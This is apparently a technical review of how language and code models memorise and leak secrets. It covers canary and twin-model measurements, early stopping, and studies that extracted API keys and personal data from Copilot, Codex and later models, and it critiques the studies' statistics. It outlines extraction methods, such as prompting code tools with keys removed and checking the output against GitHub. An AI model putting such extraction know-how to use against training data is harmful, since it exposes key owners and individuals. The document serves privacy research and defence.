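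Fewer copies thus lower a secret's risk, but unusual content can raise it. For *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted several kinds of canary in a training run of 210 billion tokens and measured how much the finished model revealed about them. Canaries that used rare tokens were the most exposed, and those made of random tokens were the least. Increasing the number of copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 only doubled the measured risk. Some of these canaries were detectable after a single appearance, while standard tests found no trace of ordinary text that had appeared once. However, detecting that a string was in the training data is much easier than getting the model to output it.

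## Secrets graded by how hard they are to derive

Canary experiments vary how often a secret appears, but most canaries are random, so no model could work them out. Testing whether difficulty itself affects memorisation requires secrets that differ only in whether a model can derive them from the surrounding text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built such a set for their study of fine-tuning, which is the closest test so far of whether models memorise secrets more when they are harder to derive.

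### Comparing a model with its twin

The researchers split a dataset at random into two halves, with each secret in only one of them. They then fine-tune two copies of the same model in the same way, one on each half. For any secret, the model that trained on it is the target, and the other is its twin. The target reference advantage, or TRA, is

TRA = average over the secret's tokens of (ln p_target − ln p_twin)

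where each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct token after the text before it.

Suppose a secret has four tokens, and the target gives each a probability of 0.5 while the twin gives each 0.1. The TRA is ln 5, or about 1.6, and the target is 5⁴ = 625 times as likely as the twin to produce the whole secret. A default password has a TRA of zero if both models give every token a probability of 0.9.

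The memorisation score, p_in − p_out, would be about 0.06 for the four-token secret, because the target still produces the whole string just 6 per cent of the time. But a secret with a large TRA can still be very hard to extract. If training raises the probability of each of a key's 20 tokens from one in a million to one in a thousand, the TRA is 6.9, but each sample an attacker draws from the model has only a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of containing the key.

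*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* needed 400 models for each collection of documents. Two are enough here because each trains on a different half of the data, so every secret has one model that trained on it and one that didn't. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prove that when each model gets half the data, TRA averaged over random splits and training runs equals the gap in log-probability between models trained with a record and models trained without it. A single pair gives a noisy estimate for any one secret, so the method is more reliable for comparing groups of secrets.

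It also depends on each secret being unique, since a key with copies in both halves will have a TRA close to zero.

### Five rules for one number

The difficulty test, APEX-L, uses invented files about job applicants, each containing a few hundred words of hiring paperwork such as emails, interview notes and forms. The model reads a file, with the applicant's name and application number repeated at the end, and must produce a "portal number". The file never states this number, but a fixed rule determines it from six details in the file, including the minute the application arrived and the recruiter's queue number.

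There are five versions of the rule. The examples below are for an invented applicant with minute 42, queue 7, source code 3 and assessment scores of 4, 2, 5 and 3:

| Level | Rule for the portal number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A code for the type of job, from a ten-entry table, then the minute | P, job code, 42 |
| 2 | Four digits from the file, each shifted by a fixed amount | P7901 |
| 3 | Two sums of details, each reduced to its last two digits | P4917 |
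| 4 | 167 × minute + 1,103 × queue + 1,667 × source, reduced to its last four digits | P9736 |
| 5 | A similar weighted sum that uses all six details | Four digits after the P |

The files are identical at every level, so only the difficulty of the rule changes. During training, a model can lower its loss on a portal number by working it out from the file or by linking it to the applicant's name. To measure that link, the researchers remove the file and leave only the name and application number, from which no rule can recover the portal number.

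Models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 applicants for 150 passes, learned the level 1 rule but none of the rules at levels 2 to 5. Given the files of new applicants, they produced the right level 1 number 30 to 100 per cent of the time.

The researchers first examined each model at the point where its validation loss was lowest, where a developer would normally stop training. The models had memorised almost nothing at level 1 and more at every other level, but the amount followed no particular order across levels 2 to 5. Validation loss reached its minimum within ten passes at these levels, before the models had linked most of the numbers to names.

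With further training, the models generally began to memorise more when the rule was harder. By the end, models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters could reproduce the exact number from the name alone for 15 to 20 per cent of the training applicants at level 4. The twins reproduced none of them. Contrary to this pattern, the largest model memorised less at level 3 than at level 2, but this was a single training run.

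A longer experiment with 200 applicants and 425 passes produced a much wider spread across the levels. The ratio of the probability the target gave a number to the probability its twin gave it was below 10 at level 1 and several thousand at level 5. Models in this experiment also had to copy the applicant's email address, phone number and other details from the file. Their memorisation of these details did not change with the level, so the harder rules had not simply made the models memorise more of everything.

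The clearest difference is between rules the models can learn and rules they can't. The order among levels 2 to 5 is harder to explain, because the models failed to learn any of these rules. Perhaps they partly learned the easier ones, which would make memorising the numbers less useful. That would also explain the exception at level 3.

These results agree with the prediction that secrets that are harder to derive have higher memorisation scores, but they don't support Feldman's explanation of why models memorise. A model that can't find the rule can't use one applicant's level 5 number to predict anyone else's. The models stored these numbers after their loss on new applicants had stopped improving, so the cause must be the pressure to fit the training data.

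A level 1 number isn't necessarily private either. Anyone who has an applicant's file and the trained model can often get the number, even if that applicant was never in the training data.

### Rare secrets among easy examples

In a second experiment, the model had to copy an applicant's details from the file in most of the 2,000 training examples, which is easy to learn. In the other 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the file. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on those 20 to 200 examples alone.

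The smaller the share of favourite-number questions, the more strongly the models memorised each answer. Models trained on the questions alone also memorised more when there were fewer questions, so the easy examples don't explain most of this trend. At shares of 5 and 10 per cent, adding the easy examples made little difference.

Adding easy questions made a large difference when the 20 original questions were 1 per cent of the training data. With only the 20 to learn from, validation loss was lowest after one pass, because there was no pattern to find. With 1,980 easy questions added, the model kept getting better at copying for about ten passes, and it saw the 20 favourite numbers again in each. The probability of the correct number, relative to its twin's, ended up 66 times higher than without the easy questions in the 70-million-parameter model and 15 times higher in the 160-million-parameter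 one. These figures are rough, because across three runs of the smaller model the correct number ranged from about 100 to nearly 9,000 times as likely as its twin.

A related test used real medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. The researchers added 20 cases to 2,000 easy applicant files, trained a 160-million-parameter model, and asked it for the diagnosis given only the identifier. The target gave the correct diagnosis about 4,400 times the probability that its twin did, compared with 5 times when it had trained on the 20 cases alone. When most of the training data came from the task the model couldn't learn, training stopped early and the advantage disappeared.

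It also disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the easy task within two passes, so training stopped before they had gone through the cases many times. But the number of passes isn't the whole explanation, because with a lower learning rate the small model went through the data 129 times and still memorised almost none of the diagnoses.

The experiment shows that a secret can become riskier because of the data around it, if that data gives the developer a reason to keep training. It doesn't suggest that a key in one file is more likely to leak than a key in fifty. "Rare" means something different here than in the canary experiments, since each favourite number appeared in one training example, whatever the share of such questions.

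### Why early stopping protects these secrets least

Early stopping means keeping the version of a model that had the lowest validation loss. It does prevent a good deal of memorisation. The researchers trained 35 combinations of rule and dataset size, once to the lowest validation loss and once for longer:

| Average over the 35 combinations | Lowest validation loss | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
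| TRA of the secrets | 0.84 | 4.03 |
| Exposure (maximum 6) | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Secrets ranked first among the candidates | 8% | 27% |

Validation files contain different secrets from the training files. Validation loss can therefore keep falling while a model memorises every key it trains on, as long as its predictions for ordinary text keep improving. In a file of 1,000 tokens with a 20-token key, the other 980 tokens largely determine when training stops.

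The researchers saw this in 3,268 student essays, in which the curators had replaced real names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones. Memorisation of these details rose from the start of training, while validation loss was still falling. In two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, validation loss after one pass and after two differed by less than 0.02, but leakage differed by about a factor of two. A developer who used validation loss to choose between those versions would have picked the level of leakage more or less by chance.

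Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found the same problem in models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters, which often memorised many passages before validation loss reached its minimum. Slack and Al Moubayed suggest stopping training instead when a model's output shares too many runs of four to six tokens with the training text, since partial copying usually came before exact copying, most clearly with phrases of code. This rule roughly halved the share of passages reproduced exactly, but performance on the fine-tuning tasks fell by about 8 per cent. The rule also averages over the training set, so it could miss a few heavily memorised keys.

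An attack's average success rate can also hide the risk to individuals in medical models. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026) tested attacks designed to determine whether a patient's records were in the training data. The attacks were almost always right about some patients even when overall success was close to chance, and under-represented groups faced disproportionately high risk.

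Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on memorisation when they stopped training at the lowest validation loss. Models of all three sizes memorised about the same amount of the applicant files. The 1-billion-parameter model memorised the most from the essays when every model had the same learning rate, but less than the 70-million-parameter model when the larger model's rate was ten times lower. Larger models memorised more of the medical cases. Slack and Al Moubayed also found that memorisation increased with size, from 12 per cent of passages in a 2.8-billion-parameter model to 26 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one, but they counted exact copies of ordinary text, not secrets.

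### Penalising the advantage

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use TRA to reduce memorisation. Their method, TRAP, first trains the twin normally, then adds w × max(0, TRA − ε) to the target's loss on each token, where w is the strength of the penalty and ε is the TRA above which it applies. Developers don't have to mark which tokens are secret. If no token's TRA exceeds 0.05, a 30-token key can be at most about 4.5 times as probable under the target as under the twin. The researchers measured leakage on a scale from 0, where an attacker can't tell trained secrets from unseen ones, to 1, where the attacker always can. In the 160-million-parameter model with 1 per cent favourite numbers, TRAP cut leakage from nearly 1 to 0.14, close to the 0.11 of an untrained model, while the loss on new examples rose from 0.012 to 0.014. Differentially private training reached the same leakage with a loss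 of 0.050. On the medical cases, TRAP raised the loss more, from 2.28 to 2.92, when it brought a 1-billion-parameter model's leakage down to about the level of chance.

Suppressing favourite numbers did little harm, as one would expect if memorising them was useless. But a rare and useful detail that appears in only one half of the data also has a high TRA, and the penalty suppresses it too. Feldman's theorem implies that this should reduce accuracy on rare kinds of example, though the average loss would barely change.

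### From applicant files to code

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on documents about people, not on code. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the five-level test had 1 billion. But a configuration file resembles the student essays, since it has a few unpredictable tokens in text that is otherwise easy to learn. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code therefore has reason to worry about early stopping. The results are weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model may see most files only once.

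The secrets were also short. A four-digit number contains far less information than the random part of a GitHub token, so a model that can reproduce a fifth of the portal numbers may not be able to reproduce a single key.

The order of the five levels also doesn't help rank random keys against each other, because no model can derive a random key. Yang and colleagues found that in code models, keys that were hard to fit leaked less often.

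## Real credentials reproduced by code models

Researchers who plant secrets in training data, or invent files about job applicants, know what the model trained on, but they usually don't know this for code models in everyday use. They can get one of these models to produce something that looks like a key, but they then have to find out whether the key ever existed, whether it was in the training data, and whether it still works.

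### Early tests of Copilot and Codex

Early tests focused on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, tested Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer and four other tools. They built 900 prompts from public files that contained keys, removing the key for the tool to fill in. Copilot returned 2,702 well-formed keys and CodeWhisperer returned 129. A key counted as well-formed if it fit a provider's format and passed simple checks for randomness.

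The researchers found 200 of the keys Copilot produced, about 7 per cent, on GitHub. They distinguish strong memorisation, where a tool returns the same key they removed, from weak memorisation, where it returns a real key from somewhere else.

The researchers tested only three types of key and confirmed that two keys worked. All three types open only a sandbox, a test environment kept apart from real customers and money. Both working keys were samples from the documentation of the payments company Stripe. Copilot had therefore memorised real strings, but the tests did not show that it gave anyone access to anything an owner wanted to protect.

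In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) looked for all kinds of personal information in the output of Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot at the time. They collected five outputs for each of 512 prompts and confirmed 43 leaks. They report this as about 8 per cent of prompts, which works out at 1.7 per cent of outputs.

Fifteen of the leaks were dates of birth, nine were email addresses and six were phone numbers. Only two were passwords, PINs or tokens, and one was a private key. Niu and colleagues attribute the low number of secrets to GitHub's scanning service, which warns programmers when they publish one. But only ten prompts were for a private key, so one leak is too few to show that the model was less likely to reveal keys than email addresses.

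In 30 of the 43 cases, the information belonged to someone other than the subject of the prompt, often a person listed in the same file. A search for only the subject's own information would have missed these leaks.

### Later models

Both studies are now history, because GitHub and OpenAI have long since replaced the models. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, tested five later ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They made 6,000 requests to each model, used another language model to discard implausible outputs, searched GitHub for the rest, and checked the matches by hand. These are some of the averages for the three OpenAI models:

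| Kind of string | Requests | Plausible outputs | With 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | Confirmed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 400 | 157 | 61 | 9 |
| Email address | 600 | 152 | 20 | 15 |
| Account or username | 800 | 67 | 37 | 28 |
| Password | 800 | 132 | 25 | 13 |
| Secret key | 400 | 181 | 10 | 8 |

The researchers confirmed about 18 leaks per 1,000 requests to the OpenAI models and 13 per 1,000 to the DeepSeek models across all kinds of information. For keys alone, the rates were 20 and 15. The OpenAI models declined 39 per cent of the requests and the DeepSeek models 31 per cent, so the leak rates depend on how often the models decline as well as on what they have memorised.

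Ge and colleagues also applied the older CodexLeaks method to the later models. It produced passwords, keys and similar secrets in about 6 of every 1,000 responses, almost the same as the 6.4 that Niu and colleagues had found in Codex. The comparison is rough because the two teams used slightly different categories and judged for themselves what counted as a leak, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

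These five models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that three models from different developers returned keys that match public files on GitHub. They did not test whether any of the keys worked.

Developers train a model further before they release it, and this can change what it reveals. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2, the successor to StarCoder, on 20,000 Java files. The 15-billion-parameter version exactly reproduced 45.5 per cent of a set of snippets from its original training data before fine-tuning and 15.5 per cent afterwards. Recall of licence texts fell from 76 to 12 per cent. Recall of dictionaries and other blocks of data, where one might expect to find credentials,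 fell less, from 81 to 29 per cent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the examples a model had memorised during fine-tuning remained memorised after this stage. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove a secret.

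### Invented keys and memorised keys

A model trained on thousands of Google keys can learn their prefix, length and permitted characters without memorising any one of them. When it completes a line that sets a key, it can then invent a string that has the right format but does not give access to anything.

Finding the key in public code is strong evidence that the model didn't invent it. A Google key has 35 characters after its prefix, which allow about 10⁶³ combinations. Even if a trillion such keys existed, a random guess would match one about once in 10⁵¹ attempts.

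A matching name or date is much weaker evidence of a leak, because a model can easily produce a common name or a plausible date of birth that it never saw attached to a particular person. In Ge and colleagues' tests, 61 names from the OpenAI models had matches in the chosen range, but human reviewers confirmed only 9 as leaks. Pappu and colleagues guard against lucky guesses in code by comparing the trained model with a control model that did not train on the examples.

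A key with no match may be invented, or it may come from a file that its owner has deleted or that GitHub's search doesn't cover. The origin of about 2,500 of Copilot's 2,702 keys is therefore unknown. A match also shows only that the string is public now. If a programmer publishes generated code containing an invented key, a later search will find it and the key will look memorised.

The model's probabilities also provide evidence. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all produced by the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2. They counted a key as real if it still connected to its service, or if it appeared on GitHub and not just as a usage example.

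With real Google keys, the model usually gave low probabilities to the first five or so tokens, after which the probabilities rose quickly. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 for the 100 real keys but scattered between 0 and 0.9 for many of the invented ones. In real keys, the chosen token also tended to be much more probable than the next most likely one. The tokens of real keys typically covered several characters, while those of invented keys were often single characters, and some invented keys began repeating the same few characters. The researchers found similar differences in probability for the other types of key.

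The model's uncertainty at the start of a key probably reflects competition between memorised keys. Suppose a model has perfectly memorised 50 Google keys that all follow similar code. The code doesn't show which one comes next, so the model gives each a probability of at most about 0.02. Once the first few tokens have narrowed the choice to one key, the model predicts the remaining tokens with near certainty.

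In this example, p_in for the whole key is low and so is its memorisation score, even though the model has stored the key completely. A low p_in therefore doesn't always mean that a model has failed to store a string, because the code before the string may be too common to identify it. Nie and colleagues could only examine real keys that the model output, so their results don't show how the probabilities behave when it has stored only part of a key.

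The same confidence appears when the memorised string is not a secret. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder, had memorised a sample key for Tencent's cloud service, and a classifier trained on the differences found by Nie and colleagues wrongly labelled it as real. In a further test on eight types of credential, the models returned few real AWS key IDs, although these were the most common type on GitHub. Nie and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly memorised a widely shared sample. This fits Feldman's argument, which implies that memorising samples helps a model's performance more than memorising private keys.

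A sample that works is harder to exclude. Nie and colleagues' test for real keys accepts any key that connects to its service, so it would have accepted the two Stripe keys that Huang and colleagues confirmed.

### Whether the recovered keys were rare

Feldman's theorem is mainly about examples that appear once, so it matters whether each recovered key came from one file or many. Niu et al. and Ge et al. both searched GitHub for each string, but they report only how many strings had between 1 and 100 matches, which doesn't distinguish a key with one match from a key with ninety.

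They chose this range because a string with no matches can't be verified, and one with more than 100 is unlikely to be private. The upper limit sensibly removes default passwords. It would also remove a private key that had spread to several hundred files, even though tests with planted secrets show that repetition makes a string easier to extract. Even an exact count would include only the copies on GitHub on the day of the search, and the key's owner might already have deleted most of the copies that the model trained on.

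Nie and colleagues report how many files contain each type of credential, but not how many contain each individual key. Their search found 8,777 files with a Google OAuth client ID, which identifies an application to Google, and 569 with a Stripe test key. Yet the models returned Stripe test keys more often than any other type, and very few client IDs. The researchers point to length as an explanation, since a client ID has 12 digits and 32 other characters that vary, while the Stripe key has 24 characters.

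Repetition could also explain the difference. Nearly every client ID might be unique to one application, while a few Stripe keys from tutorials might account for many of the 569 files. The number of files containing a type of key doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a common type can consist entirely of singletons.

The experiments by Salerno and colleagues give better evidence about rare strings, though they concern ordinary Java code. The researchers counted how often each 300-token snippet appeared in the fine-tuning data, then tested whether StarCoder2 could reproduce its last 50 tokens exactly. The results for the largest model, after three passes through the data, were:

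| Appearances in the fine-tuning data | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

The increase roughly corresponds to the memorisation score, with the original model used in place of one that never saw the snippet. The original model could already complete 30 per cent of the snippets in the last row, probably because many were standard licence texts, so the increase there is smaller. It would not be able to complete a random key it had not seen.

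A snippet that appeared once had a small chance of being memorised, and a second copy raised that chance about fivefold. The models reproduced many names, email addresses and GitHub links. The researchers did not measure keys separately, and a random key may be easier or harder to memorise than 50 tokens of Java.

### Leaks without a total

The same paper shows how easily selection can distort a leak rate. When given 250 tokens of a snippet from its original training data, the largest StarCoder2 model correctly produced the next 50 tokens 55 per cent of the time. But Salerno and colleagues had chosen only snippets with more than three duplicates in that data. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model reproduces code that appeared once, and it does not measure the share of all training data that an attacker could recover.

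The risk of a leak is harder to estimate for real keys, because researchers seldom know how many keys of each kind the model trained on. The risk to a key's owner depends on the share of keys of that kind in the training data that the model leaks, but researchers can usually calculate only the number of leaks per prompt.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the training data contain 990,000 keys that appear once and 10,000 that appear at least fifty times. An attack recovers 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 1 in 50 of the second.

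| | Appear once | Appear fifty times or more |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the training data | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each leaks | 0.01% | 2% |
| Leaks observed | 99 | 200 |

A repeated key is 200 times as likely to leak as a key that appeared once, although keys that appeared once account for a third of the leaks. Researchers could not work out how likely either kind of key was to leak from the 299 leaked keys alone. Leaks of keys that appeared once show that a model can memorise rare keys, but not that rarity makes a key more likely to leak.

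The choice of prompts adds another bias. Huang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both took their prompts from files in which a key was still public. Owners who notice a leaked key will often delete it, so these files probably over-represent abandoned projects, test accounts and samples, and may be missing the keys their owners cared about most. Nie and colleagues warn that their method undercounts real keys, because a key that has both expired and disappeared from GitHub looks invented. They expect this to affect older models most.

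For ethical reasons, Niu and colleagues did not try to log in to any account, and Huang and colleagues tested only keys that gave access only to sandboxes. Truffle Security's 2026 scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face found 221,303 working credentials, but there is no comparable count of working credentials that code models have reproduced.

For models with public training data, such as StarCoder2, researchers could at least count all the keys in the data, including those that never leak. They could remove the sample keys, group the rest by number of copies, and measure what share of each group the model reproduces. Nie and colleagues used StarCoder2, but they checked its outputs against live services and GitHub instead of the training data.

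## Which of six kinds of sensitive string leak from fine-tuned code models

Researchers who choose the files used to fine-tune a model can measure what share of the secrets in those files it leaks. Yang and colleagues did this in December 2025 with 9,000 Java files containing keys, passwords, email addresses, IP addresses, names and usernames. They conclude that strings that are easy for a model to learn leak more often than hard ones, and that the difficulty itself affects leakage. Their counts support the first conclusion for keys and passwords but not for IP addresses, and the evidence for the second is weak.

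### The strings and the models

The researchers used search patterns and StarPII, the detector that Li and colleagues had built for StarCoder, to look for sensitive strings in code used to train language models. They used simple rules to remove common passwords, keys shorter than 16 characters, usernames such as "root", and IP addresses that work only inside a private network. A language model then judged the remaining strings, scoring each from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those above 90, or above 95 for passwords and IP addresses. Two researchers with Java experience checked 150 strings of each kind and agreed that at least 89 per cent were sensitive.

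This screening removes most default credentials, so the experiment can't test whether they are the easiest strings to extract. Perhaps one in ten of the remaining strings isn't a secret.

The researchers trained the models on about 1,200 of the 1,500 files for each kind of string. The six models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, were one version of StarCoder2, two of Meta's CodeLlama and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. (Parts of the text name a different model, Stable Code, instead of StarCoder2, but the results appear under StarCoder2.) Each model made ten passes through the training files. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

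### Confidence and variability

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Let pₑ be the probability that the model gives to the correct string at the end of epoch e, and E the number of epochs, here ten. Two statistics then describe how the model learned the string:

confidence = μ = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability = σ = √[(1/E) × Σ (pₑ − μ)²]

Confidence is the average probability over training, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Yang and colleagues calculate both using only the tokens in the sensitive string.

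Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced these measures for text classifiers in *Dataset Cartography*. They plotted each training example by its confidence and variability and saw three regions, which they called easy to learn, hard to learn and ambiguous. On a set of common-sense puzzles, a model trained on the most ambiguous third of the examples answered 78.7 per cent of new puzzles correctly, compared with 73.3 per cent for a random third and 79.7 per cent for the whole set. Many of the hard examples had wrong labels. A key can't be mislabelled in this way, because the model's task is to predict whatever the file contains.

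Swayamdipta and colleagues chose their subsets by ranking the examples. Yang and colleagues instead set cut-offs from the distribution of all the strings:

| Class | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Top quarter | Bottom quarter |
| Hard | Bottom quarter | Bottom quarter |
| Ambiguous | Any | Top quarter |

These rules leave out the middle half of the range of variability, so at least half of the strings fit none of them and go into the nearest class. Most labels may therefore depend on how the researchers defined "nearest".

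The name "ambiguous" is also misleading for secrets. Suppose the probability of a key rises steadily from 0.05 after the first epoch to 0.95 after the tenth. Its confidence is 0.5 and its variability is 0.29, which would probably put it in the ambiguous class. Yet by the end of training the model has memorised the key and is very likely to leak it.

The researchers report some easy keys with confidence near 0.9 and variability near zero. With ten epochs, the probability at any one epoch can differ from the average by at most three times the variability. A key with confidence 0.9 and variability 0.05 must therefore have had a probability of at least 0.75 after the first epoch. That would be surprising for a random key that the model had been trained on only once. Salerno and colleagues found that StarCoder2 seldom reproduced a snippet that appeared once, even after three passes.

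So most easy keys are probably not singletons in Feldman's sense. The model may have seen the key in pretraining or in several of the fine-tuning files. The key may appear twice in one file, so that the model can copy the second occurrence from the first. Or it may be a sample key that the screening missed.

### How difficult each kind was

Keys were the group most divided by confidence. At least 66 per cent scored below 0.1, while about 13 per cent scored between 0.8 and 1. Almost half of the passwords and usernames were also hard to learn.

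IP addresses were seldom hard, but most were ambiguous rather than easy, so Yang and colleagues' description of them as the easy kind is not quite accurate. About 13 per cent had a confidence above 0.8, the same share as for keys, and at least 69 per cent were ambiguous. Fewer than 1 per cent had a confidence below 0.1, a smaller share than for keys.

### What leaked

After training, the researchers prompted each model once for each training string, with 50 tokens of the surrounding code removed. They counted a leak if the string appeared anywhere in the completion. Each figure for a model is out of 1,200 strings:

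| Model | Key | Password | Email address | IP address | Name | Username |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 74 | 90 | 42 | 170 | 56 | 155 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 16 | 28 | 60 | 31 | 58 | 63 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 8 | 8 | 16 | 27 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26 | 48 | 93 | 68 | 85 | 117 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 5 | 9 | 26 | 13 | 26 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40 | 52 | 123 | 77 | 131 | 127 |
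| Total | 169 | 235 | 360 | 386 | 387 | 537 |
| Share of 7,200 queries | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Keys and passwords leaked least in five of the six models, as the researchers say. The exception, StarCoder2, leaked more keys than names or email addresses.

IP addresses fit the researchers' summary less well. They were the most leaked type in StarCoder2, but ranked third in CodeLlama 7B and fourth in the other four models. Without StarCoder2, their overall rate falls to 3.6 per cent, below the 5.3 per cent for email addresses and 5.5 per cent for names. Usernames leaked most overall and ranked first or second in every model, even though about half of them were hard to learn and the rest ambiguous. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their pattern.

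The choice of model mattered at least as much as the kind of string. StarCoder2 leaked 8.2 per cent of all its strings and the two CodeLlama models 1.7 per cent each. A key in StarCoder2 was more than twice as likely to leak as a username in CodeLlama 7B. Leakage grew with size among the Qwen models, from 3.6 to 7.6 per cent, but hardly differed between the two CodeLlama models.

StarCoder2's high rate may come from its pretraining on public GitHub code, which could well have contained some of the same files. In that case, fine-tuning would have repeated strings that were already in the model's training data.

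The totals also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 7,200 queries for keys test the same 1,200 keys on six models, and a few widely copied keys could account for many of the 169 leaks. If one key in ten is a sample rather than a real secret, the set contains about 120 sample keys. No model except StarCoder2 leaked more than 40 keys, so sample keys could make up a large part of the leaks. Checking the leaked keys by hand would show how many were genuine.

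### Whether difficulty causes leakage

Easy and hard strings might leak at different rates only because they sit in different sorts of file. A long, complicated file could make a string both harder to learn and harder to extract. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues estimated an average treatment effect, which is meant to be the change in leakage that would follow from making an easy string hard and altering nothing else. In its basic form, the calculation is

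effect = Σ P(z) × [leak rate of hard strings given z − leak rate of easy strings given z]

where z is a set of features of the file and P(z) is how common that set is. The calculation compares hard and easy strings in similar files, then averages the differences. The features were the number of lines, tokens and identifiers, the complexity of the code, and the depth, size and number of errors of its syntax tree (a diagram of the code's grammatical structure).

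These are the estimated effects of being hard instead of easy, in percentage points:

| Kind | StarCoder2 3B | Qwen 3B and CodeLlama 7B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B and CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | −45.2 | −10.3 | −15.1 | −16.8 |
| Username | −19.4 | −29.1 | −6.7 | −0.2 |
| Password | −19.3 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| IP address | −13.5 | −2.1 | −3.8 | −11.0 |
| Name | −3.0 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −0.8 |
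| Email address | −3.1 | −2.4 | −7.7 | 0.0 |

Hard keys leaked less than easy ones in every column. In StarCoder2, nearly all of the 74 leaked keys were probably easy. About 156 keys had a confidence above 0.8, and if these were the easy ones, a gap of 45 percentage points means at least 70 of them leaked. The leaked keys were therefore mostly ones the model already predicted well early in fine-tuning, which makes them poor evidence about keys that appear only once.

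Two of the columns each represent two models because the published results for those models are identical to the last digit. Their figures comparing easy and ambiguous strings also match exactly. Different models wouldn't produce identical figures by chance, so at least one set in each pair must be wrong.

Where the tables give CodeLlama 13B and Qwen 14B the same figures, the leak counts suggest that CodeLlama's are wrong. Both sets put the leak rate for ambiguous names 13.2 points above that for easy names. But CodeLlama 13B leaked only 26 names, and at least 540 names, or 45 per cent, were ambiguous, so its leak rate for ambiguous names would be under 5 per cent even if all 26 were ambiguous. Adjusting for the features of the files is unlikely to make up the difference. Qwen 14B leaked 131 names, so the figures could be its own. The screening table also repeats figures, giving 2,356 candidates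 and a pass rate of 84.89 per cent for both keys and names. A second version of the paper followed a day after the first with a file of the same size, so a major revision is unlikely, though a few corrected numbers would hardly change the size.

The results for ambiguous strings also only partly match the researchers' summary that ambiguity consistently protects keys. Ambiguous keys leaked less than easy ones in most columns, but 10 points more for the largest models. Ambiguous passwords leaked more than easy ones in every column, by 5 to 10 points. This makes sense if the model steadily memorised many of them during fine-tuning. Some easy passwords may have been easy only because the model could copy them from a nearby line, and the attack then removed that line.

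### Why the effect may not be causal

The main difficulty in treating confidence as a cause of leakage is that both depend on the probability the model gives to the secret. Confidence is that probability averaged over training, and a leak happens when the probability is high at the end of training. Finding that low-confidence strings leak less is therefore close to finding that a model seldom outputs strings to which it gives a low probability.

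Confidence is measured on the original file, while the attack removes part of the code around the string, so comparing the two shows how well the model can still reproduce a string when some of its context is missing. It apparently does so poorly for names and email addresses, whose correlations between difficulty and leakage were mostly weaker than −0.12, compared with −0.33 to −0.63 for keys. Email addresses may also get a high confidence from their predictable parts. If an address has eight tokens, and the model gives four of them (the "@gmail.com" part, say) a probability of 0.95 and the other four 0.3, the average is above 0.6 but the probability of the whole address is below 1 per cent.

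A developer could lower the model's confidence in a key only indirectly, by removing copies of the key, training for fewer epochs or reducing the learning rate. Each of these might affect leakage by a different amount, and the estimate doesn't predict the effect of any of them.

The adjustment omits some of these underlying causes. A key will have a higher confidence and leak more often if it appears in many files or appeared in the pretraining data. The researchers merged identical strings within the same file, but they did not adjust for copies in different files or for pretraining. They also did not adjust for string length, and a long key gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

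Yang and colleagues tested their estimates in four ways. They added a random variable to the adjustment, replaced the real difficulty classes with placebo ones, simulated a hidden variable that affects both difficulty and leakage, and repeated the analysis on parts of the data. They report that the estimates passed but give no figures. The placebo test guards against a method that finds effects where there are none, and the simulated variable shows how sensitive the result is to a factor the researchers missed. But the simulation can't measure how strongly copies or pretraining affected these particular keys, and none of the four tests can detect that the supposed cause and its effect are nearly the same thing.

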